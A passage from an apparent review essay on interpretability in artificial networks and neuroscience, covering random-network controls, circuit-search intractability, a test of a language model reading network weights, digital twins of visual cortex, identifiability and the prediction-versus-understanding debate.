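1 ÷ (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a result below the usual 5 per cent threshold, since 1 ÷ 21 is about 0.048. Researchers don't need to train anything to make the comparison, and some forms of it take no more computation than running the model once.

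This would catch many dead salmon, such as a probe that appears to distinguish positive from negative film reviews in a network with random weights, but it would not settle which of two good explanations is right. The paper attributes much of this problem to redundancy. If a network has two routes to the same answer and either is enough to produce it, experiments can support an explanation based on either one. Some researchers hold that a network nonetheless implements one particular algorithm. The paper doesn't dispute this, but says they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the alternatives.

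### Why nobody can try every circuit

Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit only because their networks were tiny. A network with *n* parts has 2ⁿ subsets. A network with 20 parts has about a million, which a computer can check quickly. One with 100 parts has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

A search can be easy even when there are many possibilities. A pack of cards has far more possible orders than that, yet anyone can sort one in a few minutes with a good procedure. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham investigated whether circuit searches have a similar shortcut. They proved that many versions of the problem are intractable, meaning that no procedure can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely held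 belief in computer science is wrong. Proofs of this kind concern the worst cases, so the search might be easier in trained networks, but nobody can assume that it is.

Researchers usually score the parts one at a time and keep those that seem to matter. This is fast, but it can miss parts that back each other up. If either of two attention heads can do a job alone, removing one makes no difference, so a program that tests each separately may discard both. Full access to the network does not solve this problem, because searching through combinations of parts would take just as long with perfect recordings.

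### Handing the weights to a language model

If people can't search a network efficiently, another AI model might be able to read it. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) cites a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights alone which game it had learned to play. Ahmed tested a similar ability in Claude Opus 5.5. He trained small image networks with about 125,000 weights each, pasted all of a network's weights into a prompt as text, and asked Claude what the network had been trained on. Claude could not run the network or use any tools.

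The model did some of the analysis well. It correctly inferred that one network had been trained for about three steps. The network kept a running average that started at 1 and retained 90 per cent of its value at each step, and its values were close to 0.9³, or 0.729. The model also identified CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with 90 per cent confidence, and found that the weights divided the outputs into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals.

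Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs without affecting what the network could do. The model found the two groups in their new positions but named the categories in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and all nine of its interpretations of pairs of categories were wrong. It labelled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. When he scrambled the weights so that the network no longer worked, the model still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence. It also concluded that a network which classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy had been trained on photographs of animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog".

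The reordered outputs are a good control, because a reader who traced the computation from the pixels would not need to know the outputs' usual order. But Ahmed ran most of the tests only once, on one model, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader. The results do not contradict Takehi and colleagues, and other researchers have reported up to 99 per cent accuracy for language models specially trained to simulate small transformers from their weights with the help of code. Ahmed's tests do show that a correct answer about a famous dataset is weak evidence that a model has understood the weights.

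### Missing data or poor methods

The chip, the XOR network and the image networks were all fully specified, so missing data cannot be why the methods failed on them. Better electrodes will not let researchers explain a brain with a method that cannot explain a simulated chip even from a perfect record of every transistor.

These tests remove the shortage of data by design, so they cannot show how much it limits neuroscience. Elsewhere the shortage clearly matters. For example, no analysis of the worm's wiring could have revealed the signals that the neuron RID sends without synapses. Poor data and poor methods both hold back the study of brains, and their effects are hard to separate while nobody has a complete record of a brain to try the methods on. In artificial networks, nearly all of the gap in understanding comes from the methods and from not knowing what to look for.

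Some of the faults are much easier to repair than others. Correcting for thousands of statistical tests takes a few lines of code, and so does comparing a result with a random network. Choosing between two algorithms that both fit the data requires someone to devise new experiments. Jonas and Kording believe they would have done much better with a theory of what the chip might contain. A researcher who knows binary arithmetic can look for an adder by feeding 1 and 1 into a likely group of transistors and checking whether it outputs 0 and carries 1. Nobody has a comparable list of parts to look for in a brain or a language model.

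## Predictive models used as stand-ins for brains

Jonas and Kording could break any transistor in their simulated chip, restore it and try again. Some neuroscientists want the same freedom with brains, so they are building substitutes. They record an animal's neurons while it watches videos, train an artificial network to predict the recordings, and experiment on the network instead of the animal. Many call such a network a digital twin. It is less than an emulation because it is trained only to match the recorded responses, and it may produce them through steps that are nothing like the brain's.

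### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. A foundation model is a network trained on so much varied data that researchers can adapt it to new cases with little extra training. The team used calcium imaging at six or seven images per second, so the model can't have learned the exact timing of spikes.

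The model has four parts. The first uses the position of the mouse's eye to calculate what part of the screen falls where on its retina. The second turns the mouse's running speed and pupil size into a signal for how alert it is. The third and largest, the core, combines this signal with the video and keeps some memory of earlier frames. For each position in the picture, it produces 512 numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₅₁₂, that describe what is there. The last part gives every recorded neuron one position in the picture and its own set of weights:

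response = exp(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*h*₅₁₂ + *b*)

The exponential function, exp, keeps the predicted response above zero. The researchers trained the core on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each new mouse.

A neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not match the recordings exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the responses over several showings and divided the model's correlation with this average by the highest correlation that the remaining noise allows. If the video accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in a neuron's averaged responses, a perfect model would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8, and a model with a correlation of 0.56 would score 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7.

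With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the model reached a median score above 0.65 across neurons on videos it had not seen. Models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour of recordings to do the same. The shared core also helped predict responses to artificial stimuli that were not in the training data, such as drifting striped patches and moving dots. For about 30,000 neurons, the researchers compared the orientation each neuron preferred in the mouse with the one it preferred in the model. Among the 11 per cent of neurons that the model predicted to be strongly tuned, the median difference was 4 degrees.

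These results are impressive, but a score of 0.65 means that the model accounts for only about 42 per cent (0.65 squared) of the variance that the video could explain in the median neuron.

The 512 weights carried some information about anatomy, although the model had no anatomical data. A simple classifier using a neuron's weights identified which of four visual areas the neuron was in with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It identified which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to with 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 9 per cent by chance. Wang and colleagues also built a twin of the MICrONS mouse. Researchers had to kill the mouse to map its wiring, but they can still show the twin new videos.

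The twin can't replace every experiment, because its simulated neurons have no connections with one another. The core does nearly all the computing, and each simulated neuron reads from it. Deleting one changes nothing else in the twin, whereas silencing a real neuron could affect all the cells it connects to. The twin can therefore predict how a neuron would respond to a new video, but not what the rest of the cortex would do without that neuron.

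### A model of human brain scans

Researchers at Meta have applied the strategy to people. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI scans of people watching films or listening to stories. Existing AI models convert the pictures, sound and words into lists of numbers, from which a transformer predicts the scan. The researchers trained TRIBE v2 on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others.

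In the test data with the clearest signal, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average response of the whole group, about twice that of the median participant's own scan. A single person's scan contains noise and personal quirks that mostly cancel out in an average, which helps explain the difference. When the researchers tuned the model on up to an hour of scans from a new person, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a simpler linear model trained on the same person.

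The team then repeated classic experiments on the model. They input pictures for one second at a time and compared its predictions for different categories. The predicted response peaked after five seconds, as in a real brain, and its predictions identified the areas known to respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. The model also predicted that sentences would activate the left side of the brain more than lists of unconnected words do. Neuroscientists already knew these answers, so the tests produced no new finding about the brain, but they show that the model could be useful for trying out an experiment before paying for scanner time.

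d'Ascoli and colleagues also separated the model's last layer into components and found that the top five resembled well-known brain networks, including the language and default mode networks. But this layer translates the model's internal numbers into locations on the cortex. The resemblance may therefore come from regularities in the scans, and it is weak evidence that the model computes anything the way a brain does.

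A twin also can't capture what its data leave out. For example, even a perfect model of the scans would miss opposite responses that cancel out within a voxel. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge the limits of fMRI and add that their model treats the brain as a passive observer.

### Taking hypotheses back to the animal

Chris Olah can adjust an image until it strongly activates a chosen artificial neuron, and a digital twin lets neuroscientists do the same for a real one. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used this method to find out how much an image can change before a neuron stops responding to it.

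Researchers recorded neurons in the mouse visual cortex while the animals looked at 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained a model and used it to create the image that should excite each neuron most, along with 20 others per neuron that were as different from one another as possible but still produced at least 85 per cent of the maximum response in the model. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced an average of 75 per cent of the response to the best image. Other images that differed from the best one by the same amount produced much weaker responses.

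Such images would be hard to find without a model. When the team ran 41 million pieces of natural photographs through the twin, only 0.006 per cent excited a neuron as strongly as the artificial images did. Showing all 41 million pieces to a mouse at the speed of the first day's experiment would take about 14 months without a break.

The images also suggested a new finding, that many neurons respond differently to the two halves of their part of the visual field. In one half they responded to a particular texture however it was shifted, and in the other only to a fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues suggest that such neurons help detect the edges of objects, where textures often change.

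In this case, the second day's recordings from living animals confirmed the model's prediction about which images excite a neuron, but they do not show how the neuron comes to prefer those images. To study that, Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS wiring data. They found that neurons tolerated more variation than the neurons that sent them signals, as expected if the cortex builds tolerance by combining signals from less tolerant cells. Silencing some of those inputs in a mouse would test this idea more directly.

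Other teams have relied more heavily on the twins themselves. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million images through models of two macaque visual areas, V1 and V4. Many neurons fired more in response to one kind of image and fell below their resting level in response to another. In recordings not used for training, the images that the model ranked highest and lowest for these neurons tended to produce strong and weak responses. Separately trained models also gave matching results for the team's artificial images, but this is weaker evidence because models trained on the same recordings may share mistakes. For V4, the team analysed only the 52 per cent of neurons that its model predicted well enough, so the findings may not apply to the rest.

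*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) presents a way to describe in words which images a macaque neuron responds to. A language model describes the images that most excite or suppress the neuron in a digital twin, then turns the descriptions into a hypothesis. An image generator makes new pictures from the hypothesis, and the researchers check whether they have the predicted effect. Because this check also uses the twin, a description could pass it and still be wrong about the monkey's neuron. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the mouse visual cortex. The researchers chose this part of the brain because its neurons are comparatively well understood, so they can compare the features the autoencoders find with what is already known.

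### Identical responses from different mechanisms

All this work faces the problem of identifiability. Suppose a neuron responds to a vertical line on the left or the right of its visual field. Let *a* be 1 if there is a line on the left, and *b* be 1 if there is one on the right. Here are three possible mechanisms:

| *a* | *b* | Larger of *a* and *b* | *a* + *b* | *a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
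| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the training videos never contain two lines at once, all three models will get the same perfect score. A researcher can rule out the second by showing the animal two lines. But the first and third give the same output for every input, so no picture can distinguish them. In the third, the left-hand signal inhibits a cell that carries the right-hand signal. To find out whether that cell exists, a researcher has to record from the circuit or interfere with it.

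Real digital twins differ in similar ways. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, trained eight kinds of network on the same recordings from three mice that were free to run around. Two of the networks predicted neural activity almost equally well, with average scores of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers gave both networks images of stripes at one of eight orientations and trained a linear probe to read the orientation from each network's activations. The probe was right 78 per cent of the time for the first network and 61 per cent for the second. Anyone who used these models to study how the cortex represents orientation could reach different conclusions depending on which one they chose.

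The scores still carry some information. Across the eight kinds of network, those that predicted neurons better also tended to represent orientation and contrast more clearly, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.88. But eight is a small sample, and all the networks came from the same family.

An average score for single neurons can also hide errors in how the neurons vary together. Researchers can break a population's activity into independent patterns and rank them by how much variance each explains. In the mouse visual cortex, the hundredth pattern explains about a hundredth as much as the first. Activity inside Lima and colleagues' networks was generally concentrated in fewer patterns than in the mouse visual cortex, though less so in the networks that predicted better. They also cite a 2025 study by Dario Liscai and colleagues, whose digital twins predicted single neurons well but got the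 population's patterns wrong. Correcting the patterns made the single-neuron predictions worse, so a team trying only to improve its single-neuron score would have had no reason to correct them.

### The debate over prediction and understanding

Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on such models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The article introduces a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

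Supporters can cite The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, which explains that a population of neurons often follows a limited number of collective patterns. Researchers can recover these patterns from quite different samples of the population's cells, and the patterns are similar from one individual to another. A model trained on many animals can therefore learn what they share, which would explain why a core trained on eight mice was useful for others. The patterns are often similar across related tasks too, but neuroscientists can't predict when they will be.

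The doubters reply that a model can succeed in this way without anyone learning why the patterns exist. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* compares today's models with the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for the spike. Those equations predict the spike's shape and also explain it as the result of sodium flowing in quickly and potassium flowing out slowly. Someone who understands this can work out, without solving the equations, that blocking the sodium channels will prevent the spike. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely accurate but doesn't give people a similar explanation to reason with.

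The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick makes a related objection in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026): "You can't explain one black box with another black box." She is right about mechanisms, since nobody fully understands how the models work either. But models are easier to probe than brains. Ding and colleagues did not need to understand their whole network to get a short description of what some neurons respond to. They searched the network, which they could query millions of times, and then tested the images on mice.

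Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, takes a position between the two. She accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but thinks researchers can make them more useful for that purpose by treating them like laboratory animals, which researchers can perturb and change over generations. One method is to adjust a language model so that its internal activity more closely resembles brain activity recorded during a natural task.

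### Whether accuracy costs understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta sees a deeper conflict, arguing in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018) that as models of neurons become more accurate, they tend to give scientists less understanding. Her test of understanding comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt and closely resembles the one Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman. An oracle that always gave the right answer would fail it, because nobody could tell roughly what the oracle would answer without asking it.

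One of her examples is software that uses recordings from the motor cortex to move a robotic arm. For almost three decades, engineers used a simple method that adds up the neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by the neuron's firing rate. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and fire 18, 10, 2 and 10 times a second. Up and down cancel out, right exceeds left by 16, and the arm moves right. The method assumes that each neuron's firing follows a smooth cosine curve around its preferred direction, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false. If more neurons prefer right than left, for instance, the sum is biased to the right, though in live use the brain learns to compensate. Later methods are more accurate but harder to understand.

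Chirimuuta concludes that understanding a system is different from collecting true facts about it, and often comes from deliberate simplifications that make a model less accurate but easier to think with. Her examples support this for individual models, where the trade-off seems real. It applies less clearly to a whole research programme, because scientists can use an accurate but unreadable model to find a simple description and then keep the description. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations also show that a model can sometimes be both accurate and intelligible.

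Some behaviours may have no such description. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky began his career studying the retina and birdsong, where he could trace signals from one group of cells to the next and break a complicated computation into a series of simple ones. In *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026), he recounts how working on the cortex then made him question his idea of what an explanation is. He suggests that many complex behaviours will require new approaches and perhaps a new concept of "understanding".

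This is a reasonable response to decades of difficulty, and it fits Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compressing a trained network. But a new concept of understanding would still need a standard that a model could fail to meet. If neuroscientists decided that accurate prediction counts as understanding, they would settle the debate by redefining the word.

### Predicting neurons from a few constraints

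A model may be able to predict what neurons do without being trained to reproduce recordings of them. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a network often develops the same kinds of neurons as a brain if it has to solve the same task under a few biological constraints. The two they emphasise most are that firing rates can't be negative and that activity uses energy.

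Suppose two neurons have to represent two quantities, *x* and *y*, which vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron could represent one of them, or each could represent a mixture:

separate: *x* + 1 and *y* + 1

mixed: (*x* + *y*)/√2 + √2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2 + √2

The constants at the end are the smallest that keep the firing rates from becoming negative. The next group of neurons could recover *x* and *y* equally well from either arrangement, but the mixed neurons have an average total activity of 2.83, which is 41 per cent more than the separate neurons' average of 2. A brain under pressure to save energy should therefore use separate neurons, which are also much easier for a researcher to interpret. The energy advantage depends on the task, and it can disappear if *x* and *y* are never extreme at the same time.

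Models with constraints of this kind have reproduced grid cells, including the hexagonal layout of the regularly spaced points where these cells fire as an animal moves around. The constraints also help identify which mechanism a network uses, because many mechanisms can solve the same task, but far fewer do it using little energy and neurons that can't fire at negative rates. In one artificial task that a network can solve by two different algorithms, Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy required determines which one it should use, and the choice is obvious from its individual neurons. They think the brain may be more interpretable than people often assume, as Pope also suspected.

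They make the bold claim that ion channels, dendrites, glia and, in most cases, the timing of spikes probably matter less to the brain's algorithms. They group neuromodulators separately, and think these affect how neurons carry out an algorithm but not which algorithm the brain uses. The worm's neuropeptides do not refute this, but they suggest that a model can be right about the algorithm and wrong about which cells will respond.

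Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that their thesis is far from proved. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where researchers can often state what the task is. In vision, they admit, neuroscientists often don't know the task, let alone the algorithm. Digital twins predict activity in the visual cortex better than in almost any other part of the brain, but they don't identify the task, because their only objective is to match the recordings.
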